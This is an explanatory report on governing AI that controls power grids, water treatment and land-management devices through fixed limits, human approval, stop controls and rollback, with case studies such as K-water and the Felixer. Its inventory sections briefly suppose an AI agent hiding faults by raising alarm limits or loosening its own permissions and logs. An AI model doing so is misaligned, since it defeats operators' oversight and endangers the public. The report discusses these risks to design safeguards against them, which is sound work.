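# Governing autonomous AI actions in land, water and energy systems: human approval, stop controls and rollback

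## AI systems that act on power grids, waterworks and land

Power grids, waterworks and dams have run under automatic control for decades. A controller holds the pressure in a water main, a relay opens a breaker when a line short-circuits, and an operator in a control room watches the readings and adjusts targets when demand changes. Engineers call the devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office computers that handle bills and email. Over the past ten years, some organisations have let software that learned from past data choose the targets or move the equipment itself. At drinking-water plants in South Korea, such software sets the chemical doses. In Australia, a solar-powered device recognises feral cats and sprays them with poison.

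The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI in its operations, can control the AI in four ways. Operating limits restrict the conditions in which the AI may act and the commands it may give, and something other than the AI enforces them. An approval threshold determines which of the AI's proposed actions must wait for a person's approval. A stop control, often called a kill switch, ends the AI's influence over the equipment. Rollback returns the settings, and as far as possible the physical system, to an earlier known good condition. Much of the difficulty is in reversing physical effects. Software can restore a setting in a second, but nobody can recover water that has already gone down a river or poison that an animal has licked off its fur.

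### The layers of a control system

A typical control system has three layers. The bottom layer consists of sensors that measure a water level, flow or voltage, and the motors, valves and breakers that act on the physical world. The middle layer consists of local controllers, which are small, rugged computers that each control one or a few pieces of equipment. Each controller runs a short program many times a second that reads a sensor, compares the reading with a setpoint (the target value, such as a pressure or flow) and adjusts a valve or motor speed to reduce the difference. The top layer is the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from the whole site, shows them to the operators and sends the operators' commands to the controllers.

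Hazardous plants usually also have a safety system with its own sensors and logic. Its only function is to bring equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a safety limit, for instance by shutting off a pump before a pipe bursts. Engineers keep it separate so that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot disable it. Protective relays serve a similar purpose on power grids. A safe state is a condition in which operators can leave the physical system without causing harm. Shutting the whole system down is often unsafe, because a waterworks that shuts down, for example, leaves a city and its hospitals without water.

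An AI can connect to this structure at several points. It can run alongside the supervisory system and read a copy of the data. It can write new setpoints into the supervisory system, as an operator would, or send commands straight to the controllers. A manufacturer can also build it into a device that has its own sensors and trigger. Putting AI inside the safety system would be a much bolder step. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in critical infrastructure, cites a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The cyber-security agencies of several allied countries have also issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

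### From the AI's output to a moving valve

K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, has published enough about its treatment plants for an outsider to trace one command through the layers. Its slide deck *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) lists the inputs and outputs for each process. For the inlet valve, flow meters measure the water entering and leaving the plant, and a gauge measures the level in the clearwell, the tank that holds finished water. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the sensors send their readings to the SCADA system, and the AI, trained on about three years of plant data, turns them into control values.

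The software runs every one to five minutes, predicting the clearwell level and returning a valve opening. Suppose it returns 55 per cent while the valve is at 40. In a typical plant, the software writes 55 into the field where an operator would otherwise type it, and the supervisory system passes the number to the local controller. The controller checks it against any limits the engineers have programmed, then runs the valve's motor until a position sensor reads 55. More water flows in, the level rises, and the gauge sends a new reading for the next run.

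The controller treats the number the same way whether a person or a program entered it, so a limit set in the controller applies to both, and without one the plant is exposed to mistakes by either. A kill switch stops the AI but normally doesn't undo its last command. If an engineer ends the program just after it has written 55, the valve normally stays at 55 and the tank keeps filling until fallback control (the conventional automation or manual operation that takes over when the AI is gone) moves the valve. How long the plant can wait for that depends on the size of the tank, whatever software is used.

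### Advising, changing setpoints, commanding equipment

An AI in a control system can have one of three roles, which differ in how many safeguards stand between a bad output and its physical effects. If the AI only advises, a person has to read the advice, agree with it and act. If it changes setpoints, no one has to agree, but the local controller still governs how the equipment reaches the new target. If it commands equipment directly, such as by opening a valve, starting a pump or firing a cartridge, the only remaining safeguards are the limits in the equipment and the safety system.

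One plant can use AI for advice, setpoints and direct commands. The coagulant dose and mixer speed on Shin's list are setpoints, or close to it, while valve openings and pump switching are nearer to direct commands. K-water's maintenance software gives advice, since it monitors the vibration of pump motors and suggests possible faults. A rule that depends on whether "the plant" is autonomous will be hard to apply, because that question has no useful answer.

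The word "agent" is also a poor guide to what a system can do. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a September 2026 article on AI in German grid operation, gives two meanings. The German energy agency dena uses the word for specialised software components that exchange information and cooperate by fixed rules. The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, uses it for software built on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step. The article suggests looking instead at what the system has permission to do, and specifically whether it can only read data or also write it.

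Two cases in the article show why. At a company that runs a local distribution grid, a pilot project uses a language model in planning work. One component requests a missing document by itself, and another copies details from documents, such as scanned site plans, into the company's planning data, while the specialist departments check the results. In the control room, where one would expect the greater danger, the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has presented an "AI agent" that has read-only access in its pilots and calls on analysis tools with fixed programming. The planning software changes something and the control-room agent does not. (The description of the agent rests on the institute's own press release.)

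An American research project led by Siemens Energy has the words "Autonomous Topology Control" in its title, but its software, too, will only advise human operators. Topology control is the switching of grid components to relieve congested lines. Aaron Larson reported in the trade magazine POWER in July 2026 that the software will rank switching options and that operators will review any recommendation before anyone acts on it.

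When an AI has write access, the time people have to notice an error depends on what it writes to. A value written to a local controller takes effect in seconds. An entry in a planning database moves no equipment right away, but it can cause damage later. The German pilot, for example, deals partly with construction projects, for which planners need to know what cables are already in the ground. A wrong entry could in principle lead an excavator to cut through one weeks later. A system with read-only access can also cause harm if operators accept whatever it recommends.

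### Autonomy levels and oversight modes

In 2020 the power engineering society of the VDE, Germany's association of electrical engineers, described six levels of autonomy for grid operation, from manual operation to full automation. The levels classify which decisions software may make and carry out by itself in real-time control. Haufe applies the scale's underlying question of who triggers a function and who approves it to the planning pilot. In the pilot, a fixed workflow still determines what happens after the model has read a document. The pilot would reach the next level once the model itself chose the next step and carried it out, within clear limits, without new approval.

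Sharma and Pursiainen classify the person's part instead of the machine's. They distinguish four oversight modes and assign each to a kind of work.

| Oversight mode | What the person does | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation; safety constraints and fallbacks are in place beforehand | Load balancing within milliseconds; stopping a cascade of power failures |
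| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Steady running; predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approves the action before it goes ahead | Restoring or reconfiguring service; decisions where an error could do major harm |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the points at which the AI must hand a decision up | Crises, disaster recovery, large-scale failures |

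The most important distinction for them is between a supervisor on the loop and one in the loop. A supervisor on the loop can override the machine, but the action goes ahead if the supervisor isn't watching. When the supervisor is in the loop, the machine acts only with their approval. They expect one system to use several modes at once and to switch between them, so the table describes functions rather than whole installations.

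Sharma and Pursiainen's selection criteria can conflict, though. A cascading power failure is among the most consequential events on a grid, which argues for human approval, but it can unfold too fast for anyone to approve a response. In that case they give priority to speed, on condition that the design itself assures safety. This seems right, but it shifts much of the responsibility to the engineers who set the limits beforehand, since they have in effect approved all such actions in advance. The paper offers an argument and a classification but no experiments, so it cannot show that people on the loop catch errors in time.

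### Cooling in Google's data centres

The best-known early case of direct AI control is the cooling of Google's data centres. Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind first built a system that recommended settings for the cooling plant, which operators then applied. In August 2018 the company announced that the software was now applying the settings itself. Every five minutes it read a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would change future energy use, and picked the combination that used the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen actions again before carrying them out. Operators could switch from AI control to the ordinary automation at any time. DeepMind put the average energy saving at around 30 per cent.

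The design already included limits, a second check outside the AI and a fallback. Later systems were smaller. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, working with the cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from a related method at two commercial sites. Cooling is also a relatively safe place to start, because a server hall takes some time to overheat and an operator can usually reverse a poor setting.

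### Drinking water in South Korea

K-water's system makes more decisions, and they affect drinking water. Its pilot plant at Hwaseong has run since 2022. According to Shin, the AI controls all eight processes, from intake to disinfection and filtration. Its outputs include valve openings, the doses of coagulant, chlorine and ozone, mixer speeds, and the timetables for filters and sludge collectors. Coagulant makes fine dirt clump together and sink, and the dose has to follow the condition of the raw water. Operators used to test a sample in the plant's laboratory, compare the result with a reference table and set the dose by hand, which took more than half an hour when the water changed suddenly. The software now reads temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity continuously, sorts the raw water into one of ten types, predicts a dose with a regression model and injects it.

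K-water's models are random forests, gradient-boosted trees and similar statistical methods that return a number for a given pump or valve. A language-model agent that picks its own tools can surprise its operators in many more ways, so K-water's record is weak evidence of how such an agent would behave in the same control room.

The pace of decisions limits how closely staff can oversee the software. If all eight processes run every one to five minutes, the software makes between 2,300 and 11,500 decisions a day, or one every 8 to 38 seconds. According to notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the Hwaseong plant has 25 employees, working in two shifts with teams of four, and human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses is minimal. Four people cannot review decisions at that rate around the clock and also run a waterworks. Staff can therefore be on the loop at best for routine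 dosing, and anyone who wants a person in the loop has to specify which few decisions that person would review.

Neither Shin's slides nor K-water's public page specifies which of the AI's commands an operator can refuse, whether the plant falls back to the old reference tables, or who may switch the AI off. K-water presumably has procedures for this, but these details are the most important missing facts for an outsider who must judge the system, more important than any figure for savings.

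The savings are also uncertain. Shin reports a 4 per cent cut in chemicals from the early development project at Hwaseong. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports a 14 per cent cut at the same plant. The two figures may cover different periods, and neither source explains its measurement method.

The case study also praises the plant for adjusting by itself to sudden changes, such as muddy water after heavy rain, so that it no longer depends on manual intervention in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen advise nearly the opposite. They think AI copes with the kinds of variation in its training data but may become unpredictable in events outside them, so people should take command in a crisis. Both positions can be partly right. Shin's diagram shows separate models for heavy rainfall, high turbidity and excessive algae,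 so the software has been trained on conditions like a summer storm. An unfamiliar industrial chemical in the river would fall outside that training, and if it left temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity unchanged, the dosing model could not detect it. The deployer needs to know whether anything in the plant would recognise such an event and hand control to a person.

### Feral cats in Australia

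The Felixer is a small machine that identifies and poisons cats. Land managers lease it from its maker, Thylation, and set it beside a track or fence. If it classifies a passing animal as a cat, it fires a gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate) onto the animal's flank. The cat swallows the poison when it grooms itself. No person approves the shot, because the animal passes within seconds, before a ranger could reply.

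Early models of the Felixer, a device that shoots poison at cats, had no AI. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) explains that they used four laser rangefinders to identify targets. An animal was classed as a target if it broke two beams at once, stayed below a top beam, blocked the bottom beam no longer than a walking cat's legs would, and moved at the right speed. Rickards and colleagues ran such devices without poison at sites in Tasmania and New South Wales. The devices classed cats as targets in 48 per cent of their passes, and spotted-tailed quolls, native carnivores of similar weight, in only one of 507 passes. But they also classed Tasmanian devils, an endangered species, as targets in 23 per cent of 528 passes. On the study's lethal-dose figures, one shot carries enough poison to kill half of all devils weighing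 about 1.9 kilograms, so the danger is to young devils.

The anthropologist Reardon-Smith (2025) reports in *The bush turkey among the cats* that elsewhere the sensors misidentified koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs as cats. The makers responded by adding a camera with image recognition. Newer units use the camera and lasers together, according to the Australian guidance page *Feral cat management tool*.

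Nobody can intervene in the shot, so people exercise control before and after it. A unit can run in a photo-only state, in which it detects and classifies animals but carries no poison. This is a form of shadow mode, a trial in which the AI makes decisions on live data but nothing carries them out. Official conditions require at least two weeks in the photo-only state before the unit is armed. Rangers whom Reardon-Smith observed generally continue it for several months at a new site, until the misidentifications stop. One parks employee told her that no one wants to train the algorithm, even though everyone wants the output.

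The managers also choose where the device stands and, at least on the older model, how readily it fires. Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, compared a conservative and a standard setting in the forests of Western Australia, using units that had no AI. The device misidentified one animal in 4,296 detections in the conservative setting and 28 in 3,733 in the standard one. Once armed, it also targeted fewer of the cats it detected in the conservative setting, 31 per cent compared with 42 per cent. After each shot it waited two minutes before rearming. A single dose would not have killed any of the adult native animals it mistook for cats, because those species tolerate the poison 1080 well, so the choice of poison limits the harm even when the classifier fails.

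There are few ways to intervene once the device is armed. A Bluetooth tag on a pet switches it off when the pet approaches, and the small load of cartridges limits the number of shots between visits. For a deployment of the AI version on Bruny Island in Tasmania, NRM South promised in its *Feral Cat Control Update* (2023) that the photographs would be reviewed regularly and a device deactivated immediately if it had classed the wrong animal as a target. Deactivation prevents further mistakes but comes too late for an animal already carrying the gel.

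In an earlier four-month trial on the island, without poison, five devices detected more than 1,700 non-target animals and targeted none. Even if those detections were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 0.2 per cent. They were not quite independent, since the same wallaby can walk past many times. NRM South lists quolls, potoroos, wallabies and birds among the animals, but not devils, on which the older device had failed. Cradle Coast Authority's *Current Biodiversity Projects* includes work from 2024 to 2026 to train the image recognition on devils, with the aim of lifting restrictions on the device.

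### How common direct control was in 2026

These cases do not provide a percentage, and any count would depend on how much statistical software is classed as AI. Among them, South Korean waterworks have gone furthest in giving AI direct control. Shin's slides list the system as established at 43 metropolitan plants, but this counts installations and does not show that every process at those plants runs without people. The Blue Dot case study still treats the savings from all 43 as a projection. A second operator, the city of Daejeon, announced that automatic coagulant dosing by AI would be in full operation at one of its plants from May 2025, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Busan Metropolitan City was still planning its AI infrastructure, which was due for completion in 2029.

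AI in power grid control rooms was at an earlier stage. Several of the 278 research projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 deal with grid operations, and Larson notes in POWER that nearly all the awards fund a first phase, meant to test whether an approach works. Conventional automation has opened breakers in milliseconds for decades, but the newer software mostly still needs an operator to accept its recommendations.

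## Listing the AI's possible actions and sorting them by speed, reach and reversibility

Before choosing any controls, a deployer needs to list everything the AI could do to the equipment. A waterworks that believes its software only adjusts the coagulant dose, for example, will write limits and approval rules for doses but none for the intake valve that the same account can also open. Each action on the list needs a score for how quickly harm follows, how far it spreads and how much of it anyone can undo.

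### What the AI's credentials allow

The inventory starts from the AI's credentials, meaning the accounts, passwords and access keys it uses to log in to other systems. The permissions on these accounts determine what the AI can do, and they can be much wider than its design document describes, for instance because an engineer in a hurry copied an operator's account instead of creating a narrow one. Haufe's suggestion for German grids, to look at what a system has permission to read and write, can be applied to each entry in the inventory.

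An engineer would export from the SCADA system every value that the AI's account can write, then do the same for the local controllers, the manufacturer's remote-maintenance portal and any cloud service. Each value's row in the inventory should give the range that the receiving device accepts, the largest change one command can make, and how often the AI can repeat that command. Without these details, "adjusts the inlet valve" could describe a program that moves the valve by two percentage points every five minutes, or one that can move it from closed to fully open in a single command.

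Some dangerous actions don't involve operating equipment. An AI agent could hide a fault from operators by raising an alarm limit, send a crew to the wrong power line by editing a maintenance schedule, or email a contractor an order to spray a field. The list should also include inaction, because an irrigation program that stops sending commands during a heatwave can ruin a crop.

Nobody can list everything a language-model agent might do with a general tool such as a web browser or a command line, so the table should give the tool a single row, scored by the worst outcome the agent could cause with it. If that outcome is unacceptable, removing the tool is easier than predicting how the agent will use it.

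### Time available, reach and reversibility

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort agents' actions by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action) and impact (how much damage a wrong one does). They warn that a very fine classification is hard to maintain, while a very coarse one blocks safe actions. Their scheme is for software agents in general. Actions on physical equipment also need a score for how much time there is to cancel them, because an operator can cancel a bad command to a canal gate while the gate is moving but not after the water has gone through.

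The time available is the time between a wrong action and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The staff, or an automatic safeguard, have to fit three steps into it:

detection time + decision time + time to act < time available

Suppose a tank of drinking water has room for another 600 cubic metres, and a wrong valve setting lets in 200 cubic metres an hour more than flows out. The tank overflows after three hours. If the operators notice the odd trend after one hour, then need half an hour to find the cause and five minutes to close the valve, they have more than an hour to spare. If the tank has room for only 100 cubic metres, the same setting makes it overflow after 30 minutes, before anyone has noticed. The score should therefore assume the worst conditions in which the AI may act.

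The inventory should also separately record how long each action can wait. Once a tree has been cut down, there is no time left to correct the mistake, but the decision to fell it could have waited for weeks. Disconnecting customers to prevent a grid collapse cannot wait at all. A person could therefore approve the felling in advance but not each disconnection, which will matter when the deployer sets its approval thresholds.

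Reach depends on where the water, current or chemical goes, so the site boundary is a poor measure of it. A command to one pump can change the pressure in every house in its supply zone, a dam release affects the river valley below, and the effects of a switching error can spread through an interconnected grid.

An action's effects fall into three degrees of reversibility. Operators can usually restore a setting within seconds. They can sometimes restore a physical state, such as a tank level or a battery's charge, but this takes time, energy or rain. When an action kills animals, the deaths are permanent, and operators may only be able to wait for the population to recover, if the losses are small enough. One action can have effects of all three kinds, and the deployer should score it by its least reversible effect.

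### Ten actions compared

The time scales in this table are illustrative orders of magnitude. A deployer should replace them with figures for its own tanks, power lines, soils and species.

| Action | Time available | Reach | What people can restore | What they cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding (disconnecting customers to stabilise the grid) | Fractions of a second to seconds | A district, or the whole grid if it collapses | The supply, in minutes to hours | Health of people who depended on powered medical equipment |
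| Breaker switching | Milliseconds to minutes | One line, or a grid if overloads cascade | The breaker's position | The life of a worker on a line that should have been dead |
| Battery dispatch | Minutes to hours | One site, or a region if many batteries act together | The charge | Power that was missing at the evening peak |
| Chlorine dosing | Minutes to hours, until the water leaves the plant | Everyone the plant supplies | The dose; the water in the pipes, by flushing | Illness in people who drank the water |
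| Reservoir release | Minutes to hours, until the water reaches people downstream | A river valley | The gate's position; the stored water, after enough rain | Lives lost in a flood; stranded fish |
| Irrigation | Hours to days for a crop; seasons to years for soil | A field, or an aquifer | Soil moisture | A lost harvest; salty soil, for years |
| Fertiliser spreading | Hours to days, until it rains | A field and the lake it drains into | The next dose | Nutrients already in the lake |
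| Pesticide spraying | Seconds, until the droplets land | A field and its surroundings | The spraying plan | Insects and other wildlife killed |
| Tree felling | Seconds per tree | One tree, or a forest if the machine continues | Young trees, by planting | An old forest, for decades or centuries |
| Animal control | Seconds per shot | One animal, or a population over time | The device's settings | The animal |

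Grid actions are among the fastest. AI is creating a grid that operates by the second, much faster than human operators can respond, according to an article by the American research organisation RAND. On land, many of the worst effects come slowly, but this does not always give people more time to act. If a wrong irrigation schedule damages the soil over five years and the first clear sign appears in year four, staff have one year to correct it, and perhaps less if the damage would continue after the schedule is changed.

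The scores for speed, reach and irreversibility shouldn't be added up, because actions with the same total can need different safeguards. On a scale from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe), dispatching a large group of batteries might score 2 for speed, 3 for reach and 1 for irreversibility, while felling an old tree might score 2, 1 and 3. Both total 6, but dispatching the batteries mainly requires a limit on how many can act together, while felling the tree requires someone to check it first.

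### How small actions cause permanent ecological damage

An ecosystem can absorb many small changes and then change abruptly. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) call these abrupt changes by the ecological term "regime shifts" in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, an overview of AI in farming, forestry and the use of marine resources. They describe the shifts as unwanted and sometimes irreversible, and note that they can come without warning.

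A shallow lake is the textbook example of small changes adding up to damage that is hard to reverse. Fertiliser washes off the fields and feeds algae, but for years the water stays clear because plants on the lake bed hold the mud in place and take up nutrients. Eventually the algae block so much light that the plants die, the mud stirs up and the lake turns murky. Returning to the previous year's fertiliser dose doesn't clear the water, because the plants that kept it clear are gone. An AI that sets doses field by field could cause this without making any large change.

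Extinction can follow a similar course. Take a native species with 1,000 animals, the most its habitat can support, and suppose that automatic poison devices at several sites kill some of them by mistake. In the standard logistic model of population growth, a population of N animals grows each year by about

0.2 × N × (1 − N/1,000)

if 0.2 is the growth rate when animals are few. Growth peaks at 500 animals, when the population adds 50 a year. If five sites each kill 10 animals a year, they take exactly what the population can replace, and it settles at 500. A sixth site with the same permit raises the deaths to 60 a year, and the species is gone in about 51 years.

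The decline is slowest midway, at around 500 animals, when the population loses 10 a year, or 2 per cent, which a wildlife survey could easily miss. Suppose the authorities notice after 30 years, when about 456 animals remain, and close the sixth site. The remaining animals can replace only 49.6 a year, and the other five sites still kill 50, so the population continues to fall, very slowly at first. The five permits that the species could withstand at the start now lead to extinction. Real populations also face droughts and diseases, so in practice even the five original permits would be too many.

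All six sites in this example keep to their permits, and no single site's inventory would show the cumulative harm, because each lists only 10 deaths a year. The inventory therefore needs a column for the shared stock that an action draws on, such as an aquifer, a river's summer flow or a wildlife population, and the name of whoever keeps the running total. For a similar problem with software agents, Huang and Zhou propose nested limits to contain actions that are individually safe but collectively dangerous. The outermost layers include a cap on the agent's total budget. For a wild species, the equivalent would be a cap on deaths from all causes, which a wildlife authority could set but a device owner could not.

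Delayed effects also accumulate. If a farm applies 500 millimetres of irrigation water a season and each litre contains half a gram of salt, the water adds 2.5 tonnes of salt per hectare. Rain or drainage may wash the salt away, but if not, the soil gets saltier every year. An AI that learns from one season's yield could overlook the problem for several seasons.

Galaz and colleagues argue that optimisation itself adds to the risk. Managing land to produce as much as possible of a few goods tends to weaken the rest of the ecosystem, including the species that pollinate crops and control pests, and leaves it more vulnerable to a drought or a new pest. Many farmers have also used precision technology to apply more nitrogen, in the hope of higher yields, although it was meant to help them apply less. Galaz and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to measure whether AI simplifies landscapes,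 because land use changes for many other reasons too. They describe possible risks but do not estimate how likely any of them is.

An AI trained on past ecological conditions is likely to fail as those conditions change, and inventory scores based on past conditions are likely to become wrong for the same reason. A river that could safely supply a given volume of water in 2015 may be unable to do so after a decade of drought, so the deployer should recheck ecological scores at fixed intervals and after extreme events.

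Research has only partly followed this up. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Google DeepMind, deals mainly with AI as a research tool for sustainability problems. The 2021 article is more relevant to scoring an autonomous sprayer or harvester, even though it predates today's AI agents.

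### Many sites running the same model

Correlated harm occurs when many sites make the same mistake at the same time, typically because they run the same model or rely on the same data. One home battery discharging at 5 kilowatts hardly affects the grid, but if 100,000 of them start discharging in the same minute in response to the same price signal, supply jumps by 500 megawatts, about the output of a large power-station unit.

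Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show mathematically why adding more models may not help. They look at the part of each model's behaviour that doesn't simply correct a gap between the current state and the true one. Suppose that N models have an average variance of σ² in this part, and that ρ is the average correlation between them. The variance of the group's average is then

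(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of models N grows, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero because independent variation averages out, but the term ρσ² stays the same. In a test with seven language models and 64 trading scenarios, ρσ² was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. More capable models also correlated more strongly. Models from the same company did not correlate significantly differently from models from different companies, although with only 21 pairs the test could have missed a modest effect. A grid operator that buys from several suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

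In the same study's simulated market, correlation did no harm while the models had good information, and the price followed the true value more closely as more of them took part. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models were trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues leave open whether this happens outside finance. A wrong weather forecast or river gauge reading could similarly mislead all the AIs that share it on farms and at dams, so the inventory should record an AI's data sources as well as its model.

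Economists have also studied this problem, as algorithmic monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each of them has. Raghavan has since co-written a more sceptical assessment, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that a quick analogy with crop failure isn't enough to show that shared algorithms are bad. Hedden and Raghavan discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, and doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere.

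Their caution is sensible, but physical systems are connected in ways the analogy alone doesn't show. Two farms that overpump the same aquifer worsen each other's shortage, and two generators that trip together leave the same grid short of power. The case is weaker where sites have no physical link, though they may still depend on each other for help. Suppose 40 waterworks each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious dosing failure. On average, 0.4 plants fail per year whether or not the failures are linked. If failures are independent, an affected town can usually borrow tankers and laboratory staff from its neighbours. If a flaw in a shared model causes every failure, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 40 plants fail together, and no neighbour could help.

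Galaz and colleagues cite the ransomware attacks that forced many meat plants in the United States to shut in June 2021. AI didn't cause the shutdowns, but they show that disrupting computer systems can halt physical work at many sites at about the same time.

A second AI that checks the first may share its weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can fail together on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. A checker built on the same model as the AI it checks therefore shouldn't lower an action's score in the inventory.

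### RAND's simulations of a grid with many AI users

Harm can also come from the way different operators' decisions combine. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), simulates a grid on which some operators have AI. It adapts a game from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, in which generators choose how much power to produce and aggregators, which supply consumers, choose how much to take. All players face a large penalty when production and consumption don't match. The paper tracks overall welfare, which combines everyone's benefits and costs with that penalty.

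In each round, the program disconnects some randomly chosen players from the communication network and gives one player the chance to change its decision. If that player is still connected, it picks each option with probability proportional to exp(T × u), where u is the option's payoff and T sets how strongly the player favours the best option. Players therefore occasionally pick poor options.

Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages that AI might give an operator, one at a time: choosing from every possible option rather than only those near the current one, getting more turns, being half as likely to lose connection, and having a higher T. Between 1 and 12 users of each type had AI, and some tests gave it only to six generators or only to six aggregators. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination.

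Only the wider choice of options caused problems. With few AI users, welfare rose slowly towards its maximum, near zero on the model's scale. With more AI users it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell to about −4.5 million and stayed there. The paper doesn't give a clear tipping point. According to its text, six AI users of each type gave the best balance of speed and stability, but the graph it cites for this is labelled as showing three.

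The size of the possible mistakes explains this result. An operator limited to nearby options can make only a small error, which the next player can usually offset, but an AI user with the full range of options can occasionally make a very large error, and the next player may be of the wrong type or too constrained to compensate. RAND's article for general readers instead attributes the result to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves. The model includes no such confusion, and in the working paper the operators without AI stabilise the grid.

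The researchers also ran a version in which AI users could choose only nearby options but kept their other advantages. Welfare settled at about −970,000, far better than in the collapsed state but much worse than the average of about −15,000 to −16,000 in the runs with one or three unrestricted AI users of each type. The restriction made the grid more stable but kept welfare low, and the researchers suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better.

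These results are weak evidence about real grids. The "AI" is a rule for choosing options, not a trained model, and the simulation doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading blackouts. The researchers also couldn't fully reproduce the original paper's results, because their version without any AI modifications fell into the bad state too. Every player in that version had the full range of options, which fits the idea that range matters more than AI as such. The working paper has had no formal peer review and presents its findings as suggestions for further research.

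The simulations support recording in the inventory how large a change each command can make, as well as what it changes. They also suggest that it matters how many other operators on the same grid use AI with a similarly wide range, which a single operator can't find out alone. RAND's researchers recommend that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, which would let someone keep that count.

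## Fixing limits the AI cannot change

Once the inventory is complete, the deployer can decide which functions the AI may never perform and what limits apply to the rest. The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because it can produce plausible but false output. They advise operators to limit the AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and to set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too low.

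The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for these thresholds. It uses the word "limit" rather than "prohibit", so it leaves room for a system like K-water's, which makes decisions too often for a person to approve each one. Such a system has to rely mostly on fixed limits instead of human approval.

### Functions to rule out entirely

The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety. A deployer who follows their advice would keep language models out of emergency shutdowns, protective relays and interlocks (logic that blocks a dangerous action, such as starting a pump against a closed valve). The agencies are less strict about other kinds of AI, and their examples of possible uses include small predictive models that run in local controllers and help maintain a known safe state.

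The deployer should also prohibit actions that would let the AI loosen its own limits, such as changing alarm settings, account permissions or logs. It should prohibit illegal actions too, and any action whose worst outcome would be both unacceptable and irreversible.

Instructions to the AI are a weak way to enforce a ban on certain actions. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a language model for water treatment that chooses only how much water to drain from a tank and for how long. Its prompt also lists prohibited actions. Software can reject any output that isn't an amount and a duration, but the list in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

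Training has a similar weakness. Developers often train control software by subtracting a penalty from its score whenever it breaks a limit. A penalty of any size makes a bad command less likely but cannot block it. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) explains that a small penalty may not stop voltage violations, while a very large one can make the software too cautious.

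### Why the safety system stays separate

The international standard IEC 61508 covers functional safety in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Under IEC 61511, engineers normally keep the safety system independent of the ordinary controls.

Suppose the ordinary controls of a chemical tank cause a dangerous rise in pressure once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose both systems use the same pressure gauge, and a faulty gauge causes one in ten of the dangerous rises. The safety system can't detect those rises, so they alone cause an accident about once in 100 years, ten times as often as when the failures were independent.

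The same calculation applies if the AI and the safety system share software. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in mission-critical engineering, the established defence against such shared faults in nuclear plants' digital controls is to use different designs.

### How ISO and IEC classify AI near safety functions

Some deployers will still want AI inside or near a safety function. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions.

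The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards don't fully cover Class II technology, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A separate scale describes how a system uses the AI. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function, and at level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separated from the safety function and cannot affect it. An AI that sets pump pressures would be at level C if its mistakes could cause the safety system to trigger more often.

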